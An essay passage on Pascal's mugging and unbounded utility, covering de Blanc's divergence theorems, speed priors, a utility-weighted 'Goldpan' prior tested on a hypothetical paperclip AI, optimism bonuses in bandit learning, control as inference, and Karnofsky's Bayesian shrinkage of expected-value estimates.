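The story is much less simple than it sounds. Our world would have to be a simulation, the world outside would have to be able to run computations of any finite size, and the mugger would have to be in touch with someone there. Suppose that all this takes 10,000 bits to describe. The prior is then about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, which is zero for any ordinary purpose, but multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths by it still gives an expected number of deaths too large to imagine. Five dollars looks like a small price to prevent them. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a probability written as a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible. If the victim finds a reason to lower her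 credence further, the mugger can add another arrow, which lengthens the description by a few bits.

An appeal to the opposite threat, that the stranger will kill the people only if she does pay, has some force against an infinite reward, as the many-gods objection does. With finite numbers, it works only if the two threats are exactly equally likely. If paying is more likely to save the people than to kill them, even by one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 is still large enough to determine whether she should pay. One of the post's commenters asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely, and another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would suggest. A third doubted that this holds for someone with such an obvious motive to lie. That doubt may be justified, but it would have to make the two credences exactly equal to remove the problem.

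Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay. But he could not name a principle that justified refusing, and he pointed out that a machine built to follow Solomonoff's rule would have no misgivings to make it reconsider. He ended the post by asking for a solution.

The victim's credence in the mugger's threat comes from a rule that ignores utility. A larger threat lowers that credence slightly, if it affects it at all. Keeping the stakes out of the prior prevents them from inflating it, but it also means that nothing forces the prior to fall as fast as the stakes rise.

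You can check an argument for this weakness without writing a program, by considering how far your credence would fall if the promised utility doubled. If it would fall by less than half, the larger promise carries more weight in the decision. If the same is true of every further doubling, the argument favours whoever promises the most.

### When expected utility has no value

Even without a mugger, someone who gives some credence to every computable hypothesis gives some to the mugger's story, and to versions with more arrows that nobody has mentioned. To find the expected utility of an act, she has to add up its utility under every hypothesis, weighted by her credence in each, and the sum may not have a value.

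Suppose the nth hypothesis on a list has a credence of 2⁻ⁿ and promises 3ⁿ units of utility. The products are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, so their sum, the expected utility, is infinite. If every second hypothesis is a threat instead of a promise, the running total swings between larger and larger positive and negative numbers, and the expected utility is undefined. If every act has an infinite or undefined expected utility, an agent cannot use expected utility to rank them. Pascal's infinite reward caused the same problem, but here every outcome has a finite utility.

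Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a variant of the mugging with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that this is the normal case. The theorem in de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) concerns an agent facing an unknown function. One can picture it as a box with infinitely many numbered buttons. Pressing a button displays a number, and the agent has pressed a few of them and is wondering about button k. The theorem assumes the following:

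- The agent's hypotheses include every computable rule that matches the results so far.
- Each of these rules has a positive prior, and some computable function gives a floor below which that prior does not fall. The length penalty meets this condition.
- The agent's utility depends on the number displayed and is unbounded, and a computable function can confirm that it reaches any size.

The expected utility of pressing button k does not converge, because there are hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their priors shrink.

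1. Number all the computer programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any program up to the nth ever outputs. Whatever computable function f one chooses, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n. If it were not, then adding a fixed amount to f would give a computable function F that is always greater than B. But a program can work out its own position on the list, n, and output F(n). Since B(n) is at least as large as anything the nth program outputs, B(n) would be at least F(n), which is a contradiction.
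2. Turn each program into a hypothesis about the box. Buttons that the agent has already pressed show the same numbers as before, and button k shows the first number whose utility is certain to be at least as large as the program's output. A computer can do this conversion mechanically.
3. The prior of each new hypothesis has a computable floor. One divided by the floor is therefore computable too, and by step 1 B exceeds it infinitely often.
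4. So for infinitely many hypotheses the utility is at least one divided by the prior, and the product of the two is at least 1. (If the utilities are negative, it is −1 or less.) A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot settle on a value.

A harsher length penalty would not help. If each extra bit divided the prior by a googol instead of two, the floor would still be computable, and B would still overtake it. De Blanc concludes that, with such a prior, expected utilities converge for a computable utility function if and only if it is bounded.

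Two years later, de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes over endless rounds and whose utility depends on its whole sequence of perceptions. If a program can confirm that this utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the utility also has no lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

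Comparing two acts by adding up only the stakes, meaning the differences in utility between the acts in each world, does not avoid the problem. The worlds in de Blanc's proof do drop out of this comparison, because the agent receives the same perceptions whatever it does, so the stakes are zero. But the argument still works if we add the condition that the enormous utility arrives only if the agent's next act is A, and that otherwise the agent sees some fixed, dull sequence. The extra condition takes a fixed number of bits, and the stakes now grow as fast as the utilities did. A matching set of worlds rewards act B, so the sum of the stakes is also undefined.

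De Blanc's second theorem assumes an agent that cares only about its own perceptions, which de Blanc compares to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of about one's family. Most people also care about things they don't expect to perceive. The mugger's victim, for example, cares about the 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths without expecting to see any of them.

An undated draft, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, sketches a version for people who care about the world itself. It describes a program that lists everything you have observed so far, then picks a number m and simulates m↑↑↑m long and happy human lives. The list takes a huge but fixed number of bits, C, and specifying m takes about log₂ m more, so the prior is about 2⁻ᶜ/m. If utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, the terms of the expected-utility sum are 2⁻ᶜ × (m↑↑↑m)/m, which grow without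 limit as m increases.

The draft admits that it is strange to suppose the universe runs on such a program. But the argument needs only the positive credence that the length penalty gives this possibility. The argument is only a sketch, and it might fail for someone whose utility rises very slowly with the number of lives. For anyone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good, however many there are already, caring about the real world probably doesn't make expected utility converge.

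### What each way out gives up

Dropping one of the theorems' assumptions can make expected utility finite again. De Blanc thinks the simplest choice is probably to bound utility. If no outcome is better than 1,000 or worse than −1,000, every expected utility lies between those numbers, because the credences add up to no more than 1. At a credence of 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, the mugger's threat then changes expected utility too little to matter in practice. Leike and Hutter's version of AIXI also bounds utility, since its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less. But bounded utility implies that beyond some point additional lives add almost no utility, which many people find hard to accept.

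Bounded utility also doesn't guarantee that there is a best act. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a wide range of utility functions and warn of cases like this one. An agent may press a button once, and gets 1 − 1/t for pressing it at step t. No outcome is worth more than 1, and every plan has an expected utility. But pressing one step later is always worth slightly more, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter therefore require utility to be continuous, which here means roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the total. So the qualification in Hájek's third premise, which requires the act with the highest expected utility "when there is one", matters even without infinite rewards.

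A second possibility is for the victim to exclude the mugger's story, and everything like it, by giving it a credence of exactly zero. Then no evidence could change her mind, even if the stranger opened a door in the sky and led her through it. She would also have to draw a line somewhere, and it is hard to see what could justify a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ people over one of 10²⁰⁰. In her defence, Putnam's argument shows that anyone with a computable prior already gives zero to some computable sequences. But the expected-utility sum converges only if she excludes the right hypotheses. It diverges even for a list with credences of 2⁻ⁿ and utilities of 3ⁿ, which can be written without up-arrow notation.

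De Blanc's third suggestion is an uncomputable utility function, such as one that values a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility has no upper limit, but only long hypotheses can promise a lot of it, and long hypotheses have low priors. The idea is mathematically neat but bizarre as a description of what anyone wants. An agent with this utility function would prefer a long stretch of random noise to a symphony of the same length, and it would have no general method for calculating how much either was worth. A similar rule for lives would value 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, a number with a short description, below a patternless thousand-digit number of lives.

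The last option is to use a prior that penalizes hypotheses for running time as well as length. Schmidhuber (2000) introduced such a prior, now known as a speed prior, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) propose a variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, in which a program contributes 2^(−length) divided by the number of steps it takes. They prove that all strings that take more than t steps to compute have a total prior of at most 1/t.

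This disposes of the mugger. Simulating 3↑↑↑↑3 people takes at least one step for each of them, so the prior of the story falls by at least as much as the number of people rises. With a 10,000-bit story, the expected number of deaths is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The same holds for the whole sum. If no hypothesis promises more units of utility than the steps it takes to run, each term is at most 2^(−length), and the terms add up to no more than 1. The speed prior achieves this without any reference to utility. It works because large populations take a lot of computing, and it would not protect someone who cared about the score on a screen, since a program can display "3↑↑↑↑3" in an instant. (The leverage penalty, a different rule, lowers a prior according to how many others the agent could affect.)

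A speed prior is also computable, unlike the Solomonoff prior, although Filan and colleagues show that their version can take an impractically long time to calculate. They show that it predicts well when the process behind the data is fast. If that process is also deterministic, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictions.

It is unclear whether slow explanations are less likely. On the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber argues that most of the data on your computer took microseconds to produce, a few files took hours and very few took days. That is true, but people choose programs that will finish while they wait, and nobody chose the universe for that reason.

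Yudkowsky's post had already raised the awkward cases. A program that simulates distant galaxies in full takes far more steps than one that draws points of light on a backdrop. If it takes 10⁶⁰ times as many, the speed prior makes real galaxies 10⁶⁰ times less probable than the length penalty alone would, which is equivalent to adding about 199 bits to their description. Evidence can normally overcome a penalty of that size, but it cannot here because a good enough backdrop would look the same through any telescope.

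## Testing a prior that rises with utility

Pascal's Goldpan, one of the priors in *Occam alternatives*, depends only on the utility a hypothesis promises, which plays no part in the length penalty or the speed prior. Its motto is that, other things being equal, "the most useful explanation is usually correct". The author had looked for a justification of Ockham's razor, found none convincing, and reasoned that an agent trying to maximise its utility cares about truth only as far as it helps. The name was partly a warning, because the author expected a naive user of the rule to fall for wagers and muggings.

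### Useful if true, or useful to believe

This rule sets a hypothesis's prior by the expected utility of believing it. That could mean the utility the agent would get if the hypothesis were true, or the utility of holding the belief whether or not it is true.

The paperclip-making AI, with its priors of 0.7 and 0.3, follows the first reading. Its two theories are possible control schemes for unfamiliar machinery. Scheme A promises 700 paperclips a second and scheme B promises 300. The AI sets its priors in proportion to these rates, then either acts on the mixture or runs experiments. Setting priors this way isn't circular, because the AI can calculate both rates without knowing which scheme is right.

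The second reading is harder to apply. A commenter imagines believing that you can fly by leaping off a cliff and flapping your arms. If you are right, you are a scientific marvel, and if you are wrong, you die. The expected utility of the belief is therefore

P(h) × (utility if right) + (1 − P(h)) × (utility if wrong)

and P(h) is the number that the rule was supposed to provide.

One could treat this as an equation and look for a credence that satisfies it, much as Bartha looks for an equilibrium. Another commenter suspected that this would push people to extremes. Someone who thinks a stock market crash is likely will find it useful to believe in one, which makes a crash seem even more likely.

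Whether that happens depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Suppose a true belief about the market is worth 5 to an investor and a false one is worth 0. If her credence in a crash is 0.6, believing in the crash has an expected utility of 3 and disbelieving in it 2, so the rule returns 0.6, and it would leave any other credence unchanged too. Adding 5 to both utilities changes none of her preferences, but the two beliefs are then worth 8 and 7, the rule gives 0.53, and if she keeps applying it her credence will approach 0.5. If she instead subtracts 1 from the original utilities, the rule takes her from 0.6 to 0.67, then to 0.78 and 0.96, and on the fourth round to 1.27, which is too high to be a credence.

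A belief can also benefit the believer for reasons unconnected with its truth, as it would in a society that burned unbelievers. The first reading avoids that complication and at least produces a number. It is also the one the author turned into a formula.

### The modified AIXI formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the ideal agent AIXI in one line. In each cycle the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. If the agent's life lasts m cycles, its action in cycle k is

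aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

The last sum is the length-penalised prior, taken over every program q that would respond to the agent's actions with the given observations and rewards. The square bracket is the reward still to come. The alternating maxima and sums select the best action at each step and average over what the agent might perceive.

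The Goldpan version changes only the last sum, which becomes

Σ(q) R(q), where R(q) = max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ], worked out as if q were the true program

R(q) is the most reward the agent could expect in the world that q describes. The reward each world offers is now counted twice, once in the square bracket and once in R(q), as the author admitted.

The formula also has a problem that the author didn't mention. Anyone can lengthen a program by adding instructions that do nothing, without changing the reward it promises. The length penalty gives these copies smaller and smaller priors, which keeps the total finite, but the modified formula counts every copy in full, so the sum is infinite if even one program promises any reward. To handle infinitely many programs, the author suggested giving each an infinitesimal weight. A commenter replied that the result would then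 depend on the order in which the programs were listed, and the author accepted that this was damaging.

The natural repair is to keep the length penalty and multiply it by the promised utility, so that the prior of a program q is proportional to 2^(−length of q) × R(q).

### What a bigger promise buys

Even with only two control schemes, the rule needs a zero for the utility scale, and the AI's preferences don't provide one. Suppose its designers add 1,000 units to its utility whichever scheme is right. It will make the same choices between gambles as before, but the promises rise from 700 and 300 to 1,700 and 1,300, so the priors move from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.57 and 0.43. If the designers instead subtract 300, the promises are 400 and 0, so the AI starts with a prior of 1 on scheme A and no experiment can persuade it of scheme B. If they subtract 500, the promises are 200 and −200, which add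 up to zero, so the rule gives no priors.

Using the stakes instead of the utilities removes the dependence on the utility scale's zero point, because a constant added to every utility cancels when one is subtracted from another. But stakes differ between choices. For the crew of the broken ship, the stakes of the repair are positive only if the ship is repairable, and the stakes of the letters are positive only if it is not. The two choices therefore favour opposite hypotheses, and each assigns a negative number to the hypothesis it disfavours, which cannot be a probability.

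Another repair is to make the prior proportional to e raised to the power of the promise. Adding a constant to every promise then multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the priors don't change. But the priors now depend on the unit. If the AI counts paperclips in thousands, its priors are 0.60 and 0.40, and if it counts them in hundreds, they are 0.98 and 0.02.

Even if everyone agrees on a zero and a unit, the size of the promise affects the choice twice, through the credence and through the payoff, so its effect is squared. Suppose the AI has to set up the machinery for one scheme, and the wrong setting produces nothing. With even credences, it would expect 350 paperclips a second from setting A and 150 from setting B, a ratio of 7 to 3. With the Goldpan priors, it would expect 490 and 90, a ratio of 49 to 9.

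This can make it produce fewer paperclips. Suppose the factory built equal numbers of both kinds of machine, and this machine's serial number is four times as common on B machines as on A machines. The correct credence in A is 0.2, so setting A would produce 140 paperclips a second on average and setting B would produce 240. The Goldpan AI updates its prior odds of 7 to 3 on the evidence and gets 7 to 12, a credence in A of about 0.37. It then expects 258 paperclips a second from setting A and 189 from setting B, so it chooses A and produces an average of 100 fewer a second than it would have with B.

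The rule also makes the future look too good. Suppose the AI can find out which scheme is right before it sets anything up. With even credences it should expect 500 paperclips a second, but with the Goldpan priors it expects 580. In general, if E[U] is the expected utility under the original prior, the Goldpan raises it to

E[U²] / E[U] = E[U] + Var(U) / E[U]

where Var(U) is the variance, a measure of how widely the promises differ. (Here it is 200² = 40,000, and 40,000/500 = 80.) The more the promises vary, the greater the overestimate.

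With the length penalty included, a promise 1,024 times larger makes up for 10 extra bits of description, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the mugger's story takes 10,000 bits, a promise of about 10³⁰¹⁰ happy lives cancels the penalty, and he can write a vastly larger number with a few up-arrows. A Goldpan prior would therefore make the victim almost certain that he was telling the truth, whereas in *Pascal's Mugging* she knows that he is almost certainly lying.

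She can have such a prior only if the weights add up to a finite total, since she has to divide by that total to turn them into probabilities. The total is

Z = Σ 2^(−length of h) × U(h)

which is just the expected utility under the length penalty alone. De Blanc's theorem shows that such sums diverge when utility is unbounded, and then there is no Goldpan prior to use. Even when Z is finite, there may be trouble. Suppose the nth hypothesis on a list has an original prior of 2⁻ⁿ and promises 1.5ⁿ units. The expected utility is 3, so the Goldpan prior exists. But the expected utility calculated with the Goldpan prior is infinite, because its terms grow by an eighth from each hypothesis to the next. The rule has taken a problem that expected utility theory could handle and made it unmanageable.

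Bounded utility prevents both failures, but the rule remains easy to exploit. A salesman who wants the AI to try scheme A can claim that scheme A makes 7,000 paperclips a second. If the AI accepts that figure as the scheme's payoff, its prior for A rises from 0.7 to 0.96, although the salesman has offered no reason to think the machinery follows that scheme.

### The author's replies

One commenter objected that the Goldpan is circular for anyone who values truth. The author answered that the same criticism applies to Ockham's razor, since someone could equally say they value truth, not simplicity.

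This point has some merit. Philosophers have found the razor hard to justify without relying on it, and the theorems about AIXI don't help. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by Solomonoff's prior. An agent with Goldpan weights could likewise be said to maximise reward averaged with Goldpan weights.

But simplicity is more plausibly connected with truth than utility is. Bickel (2020), in *An Explanatory Rationale for Priors Sharpened Into Occam's Razors*, argues that complicated distributions of data tend to need more coincidences to produce them, and that priors should favour simpler ones to that extent. It is hard to think of a similar reason why hypotheses that promise more utility should be more likely to be true. An AI that could make 300 staples a second under scheme A and 700 under scheme B would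 start with the paperclip AI's credences reversed. The two AIs would disagree about the same machinery, given the same evidence, only because they wanted different things from it.

The comparison with Ockham's razor also proves too much, because if the lack of a justification for simplicity excuses a prior that rises with utility, it equally excuses one that falls with utility. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the comparison to defend a prior that gives huge promises too little credence to dominate a decision. The post suggests that such a prior, like the razor, may have no purely epistemological justification but that practical people should adopt it anyway.

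The author next replies that opposite promises cancel. A theory that lets you predict a crash is as useful as one that lets you predict a boom, so the author suspected that their contributions would balance. They do if the only choice is between betting on a crash and betting on a boom, but both hypotheses can still gain credence at the expense of a third. Suppose an investor starts with credences of 0.2 in a crash, 0.2 in a boom and 0.6 in a quiet year, and can gain 10 units from a crash or a boom but only 1 from a quiet year. Multiplying each credence by its gain gives weights of 2, 2 and 0.6, so the Goldpan gives the crash and the boom about 43 per cent each and the quiet year 13 per cent. She would then pay up to 87 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the market moves sharply either way, although it was worth 40 cents to her before.

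The most persuasive reply is the last one, that a prior is only a starting point and decisions depend on credences after the evidence is in. The author argues that with enough evidence, it hardly matters whether the prior favoured useful hypotheses. Each bit of evidence (a likelihood ratio of 2) cancels one doubling of the promised utility, so cancelling an N-fold increase takes log₂ N bits.

| Size of the promise compared with its rival's | Bits of evidence needed to cancel its effect on credence |
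|---|---|
| 7/3 times larger, as with the paperclips | 1.2 |
| A million times larger | 20 |
| 10³⁰ times larger | 100 |
| 3↑↑4 times larger (a tower of four threes) | about 12 trillion |

A short experiment will correct the paperclip machine, but correcting the last row at one bit a second would take about 380,000 years, and the mugger can lengthen that by adding more threes. Some hypotheses, such as a paradise that begins after death, cannot be tested while the answer is still useful to someone deciding how much credence to give them.

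### Optimism that experience can correct

The reply from evidence works best when the same choice comes up repeatedly. In such problems, engineers bias their estimates towards hypotheses that promise more reward, often with good results.

The reason is that people tend to discover when they have overestimated something, but not when they have underestimated it. Someone who overrates a restaurant will eat there and find out, but someone who underrates it will stay away and never learn that it is better than they thought. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in learning agents. An agent that always fits a model to its data and then does what is best according to that model can settle on a model that is right about everything the agent does but too pessimistic about what it never tries.

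P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proposed a remedy in 1982. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes their method, which multiplies the likelihood of each model by J^α(t), where J is the best long-run reward available if the model is true and t is the number of rounds so far. The exponent α(t) grows without limit but more slowly than t. If it were always 1 and the models started with equal weight, this would be the Goldpan formula. If α(t) = √t, then after 10,000 rounds a model whose J is twice its rival's gets a bonus of 100 bits. If each round supplies even a tenth of a bit of evidence against that model, the evidence will total 1,000 bits and outweigh the bonus.

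Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, shows why a bonus can help. In Thompson sampling, an agent repeatedly draws a model at random, in proportion to its credences, and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted models and two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 0.5 under every model. Action 2 gives 1 under the true model and less than 0.5 under the other 999. The agent will try action 2 only if it draws the true model, and it learns nothing from trying action 1. After 1,000 rounds, there is still a 37 per cent chance that it has never tried the better action.

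Zhang's remedy multiplies a model's weight in each round by e^(λ × promise), where the promise is the best reward the model allows, up to a fixed cap, and λ sets the strength of the bonus. With λ = 0.1, the true model gains about 5 per cent on each of its rivals every round. By round 139 it has as much weight as all of them together, if the agent hasn't found it sooner. Zhang suggests that starting with a large λ and letting it fall to zero would work best in this example.

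*High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2026) proves that, with this method, the agent's total shortfall against the best possible choices is very likely to stay small, not just small on average. When the rewards depend linearly on d features, the shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as d√T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Results in practice are more mixed. Mete and colleagues added an optimistic bias to DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly by imagining what its actions would lead to, and its mean score on a set of Atari games rose from 97 to 153 per cent of the human benchmark. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025) found that the bonus generally helped in simple linear and logistic problems but tended to hurt with neural networks. Larger bonuses helped when the agent could sample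 its credences accurately and hurt when the sampling was noisy.

This is the best case for a utility-tilted prior, but it doesn't make the tilted numbers good credences. Zhang proves that ordinary Thompson sampling already does well on average if the prior is right. The bonus protects against a prior that is wrong in an especially awkward way. An agent that counts what it could learn also has a reason to experiment without raising any credence. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, give a problem in which a familiar action always yields a reward of 1 and an untried one yields either 2 every time or −2 every time. Trying it once reveals which. Compared with the familiar action, the agent loses 3 on that try if the reward is −2, and gains 1 in every round if it is 2. With 1,000 rounds to go, an agent with a credence of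 only 0.01 in the good case therefore expects to gain about 7 by trying.

The bonus is safe because the promise is bounded and the agent tests it, so a false promise soon loses its weight. Zhang caps the promise, and Li and colleagues assume that every expected reward lies between −1 and 1. The mugger's victim has neither protection, because the mugger's promise has no cap and she has to decide before she can test it.

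### Planning as if success were evidence

Researchers have also raised credences by reward without intending to. Control as inference is a way of planning that treats the choice of actions as a problem in probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account. Imagine a signal that reports whether the agent is doing well, and let the chance of a favourable signal be e^r, where r is the reward. (Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but one can subtract the largest reward from all of them.) The planner then supposes that the signal is favourable at every step and uses Bayes' rule to work out what the agent probably did. The result is

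P(sequence of events | success) ∝ P(sequence of events) × e^(total reward)

A prior that rises with utility is harmless in a deterministic world. Only the agent's actions are uncertain there, so giving more probability to rewarding sequences of actions just means preferring good plans.

If chance plays a part, the formula also changes the probabilities of events that the agent cannot control. Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of a reward of 10 and a reward of 0 otherwise. The weights are 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220.3 and 0.99 × e⁰ = 0.99, so the probability of winning becomes 220.3/221.3, or 99.6 per cent. That would be the correct probability that the agent won if a favourable signal had arrived, but none has, so the chance of winning is still 1 per cent.

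The result also depends on the unit of utility, as it did for the paperclips. If the same prize counts as 1 instead of 10, the calculation gives a 2.7 per cent chance of winning. Levine's account includes an adjustable number, the temperature, that rescales rewards in this way.

An agent that planned with these probabilities would take very bad risks. The formula values an action at the logarithm of the average of e^(reward). For this gamble that is 5.40, so the agent would prefer it to a certain reward of 5, although the gamble's expected reward is only 0.1. If losing gave a reward of −100 instead of 0, the expected reward would fall to −98.9, but the formula's value would fall only to 5.39, and the agent would still prefer the gamble. Levine points out this risk-seeking and explains that the calculation in effect lets the agent influence chance events as well as its own actions.

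Levine corrects this by holding the probabilities of chance events fixed and letting only the agent's policy vary. The value of the next state is then its ordinary expected value, and the gamble is worth 0.1 again. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes this as turning the inference into a new control problem, which is fair, since simply applying Bayes' rule to success caused the optimism. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same correction and calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference".

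The problem is easy to reintroduce. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, still list "optimistic inference" as a known difficulty in planning of this kind. They report a 2024 correction by Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. Because an agent can't manipulate the noise in its environment, the correction adds a term that makes the calculation maximise expected reward again. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows that a planner can avoid the problem by keeping the model's own probabilities for what follows each action. But those probabilities shift towards valuable outcomes again if the planner uses a common approximation that treats beliefs about how the world works and beliefs about future states as independent.

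Fixing the chance events does not turn the remaining numbers into credences either. In a version of the problem from O'Donoghue and colleagues, the untried action is equally likely to pay 2 or −2, and 98 other actions pay slightly less than the familiar one. The untried action has an expected reward of 0. With weights of e^(expected reward), the agent chooses it about 0.4 per cent of the time, although there is a 50 per cent chance that it is the best of the hundred. Here the method gives a promising hypothesis too little weight. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) calls the exponential weighting "peculiar and arbitrary" and proposes using the probability, given the data, that each action is the best one.

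## Deciding whether the size of the stakes is evidence

In a gamble with fixed odds, the chance of winning is the same whatever the prize. When the odds aren't fixed, the size of a prize can be evidence about whether the offer is real. An email announcing that you have won $10 million is more likely to be a fraud than one announcing a $10 book token. This is true whether or not you want the money, so a friend who would get none of it should agree with you.

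Asking what such a friend would conclude is a good test of whether the stakes have inflated a credence. If the size of a promise is evidence, it should change everyone's odds by the same factor, whatever they want. That factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a promise of this size if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The paperclip and staple AIs fail the test because they have opposite credences about the same machinery.

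### Large promises and liars

Suppose strangers sometimes ask for $5 and promise to pay back more tomorrow, and one in ten keeps his word. Honest strangers promise $20 nine times in ten and $1,000 the other time. Liars can name any sum because they won't pay it, and they promise $20 one time in five and $1,000 the other four.

| Promise | Likelihood ratio for honesty | Credence that he will pay | Expected payment |
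|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | 1/3 | $6.67 |
| $1,000 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 | 1/73 | $13.70 |

The larger promise is strong evidence of a lie and divides the credence by about 24. But the promise is 50 times larger, so it is still the better bet.

Suspicion of liars helps even less against the mugger who threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Suppose that number takes 50 bits to describe. A truthful mugger who chose numbers according to the length penalty would name it with a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Hearing the number can therefore favour the hypothesis that the mugger is lying by at most about 10¹⁵ to 1, which makes almost no difference to a threat of that size.

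*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the website gwern.net, argues that credence should fall exactly in proportion to the size of the promised reward. A mugger who wants $20 could instead ask for a penny 2,000 times, promising a 2,000th of the reward each time. Suppose the victim's credence falls faster than the essay recommends, so that her credence in a promise of N is k/N² for some constant k. The single promise has an expected value of N × k/N² = k/N. Each small promise is worth 2,000k/N, and all 2,000 together are worth 4,000,000k/N. She might therefore refuse the single offer and accept the small ones, although the total price and the total reward are the same.

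This may not be an inconsistency, though the essay treats it as one. A bank can sensibly trust a customer with 2,000 small loans but refuse him one enormous loan, because the size of a loan affects whether he can repay it. After the first unpaid penny, the victim would also have some evidence about the other 1,999.

### Shrinking an estimate towards the prior

Honest people also make extravagant claims, usually because they have estimated something badly. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed a correction in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticized the habit of roughly guessing how much good a donation does and then treating the guess as its expected value.

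The website BeerAdvocate makes a similar correction when it ranks beers. It in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 when Karnofsky wrote. A beer with three real reviews of five stars then scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. The formula accounts for the fact that a few perfect reviews are often luck.

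Karnofsky's version uses two normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. The first is a prior for how much good an action does, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second describes the error in an estimate. If someone estimates the value at X and the error has a standard deviation of s, Bayes' rule averages the prior mean and the estimate, weighting each by one over its variance:

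adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (s² + 1)

| Estimate X | Standard deviation of the error s | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |

The adjustment barely changes a precise estimate but shrinks a rough one almost to zero. Karnofsky treats the mugger's claim as so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, and he therefore sets s equal to X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). When X is greater than 1, this value falls as X grows, so a threat to harm a hundred people should count for less than a threat to harm one.

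The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that estimates need adjusting but thought the normal distribution was wrong for the mugger. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply on LessWrong, shows how much that choice matters. On Karnofsky's prior, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10²² times less probable than the mean itself. An estimate of X whose error is as large as X favours X over 0 by a likelihood ratio of only 1.65, so the prior has ruled out extreme values before anyone makes a claim.

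The result doesn't depend on the bell shape, however. With s equal to X, the likelihood ratio never exceeds 1.65 however large the claim, so for any prior with a finite mean the adjusted value returns to that mean as X grows. Karnofsky needs a prior under which the expected value exists. De Blanc proved that the length penalty doesn't supply one if utility is unbounded, so the adjustment doesn't work for someone who starts from a length-penalty prior.

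The mugger either can do what he says or he can't, so his claim is also unlike a measurement with error on both sides. The LessWrong reply gives a similar example, in which an invention is worth 0, 1 or 100 with probabilities of 0.4999, 0.5 and 0.0001. An analysis reports the true value half the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. If it reports 100, the likelihood ratio in favour of 100 is 4, but the invention's expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54. If the top value is a million instead of 100 and the probabilities stay the same, the expected value after a report of a million is about 400. The low prior probability of the top value keeps the expected value low in the first case, because 0.0001 is small compared with 1/100, but not in the second, because 0.0001 is large compared with one in a million.

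The reply also warns against shrinking an estimate that someone has already shrunk. If a careful analyst adjusts a raw figure of 10 and reports 5, a reader who applies the same adjustment again will count the prior twice and get 2.5.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) applies a similar correction to the victim's estimate of the probability that the mugger is honest. Suppose that, on the evidence, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. The victim can't tell which kind he has met, so his estimate is a random guess between the two. The mugger asks for his guess and offers just enough to make paying look worth 1.5 times its cost.

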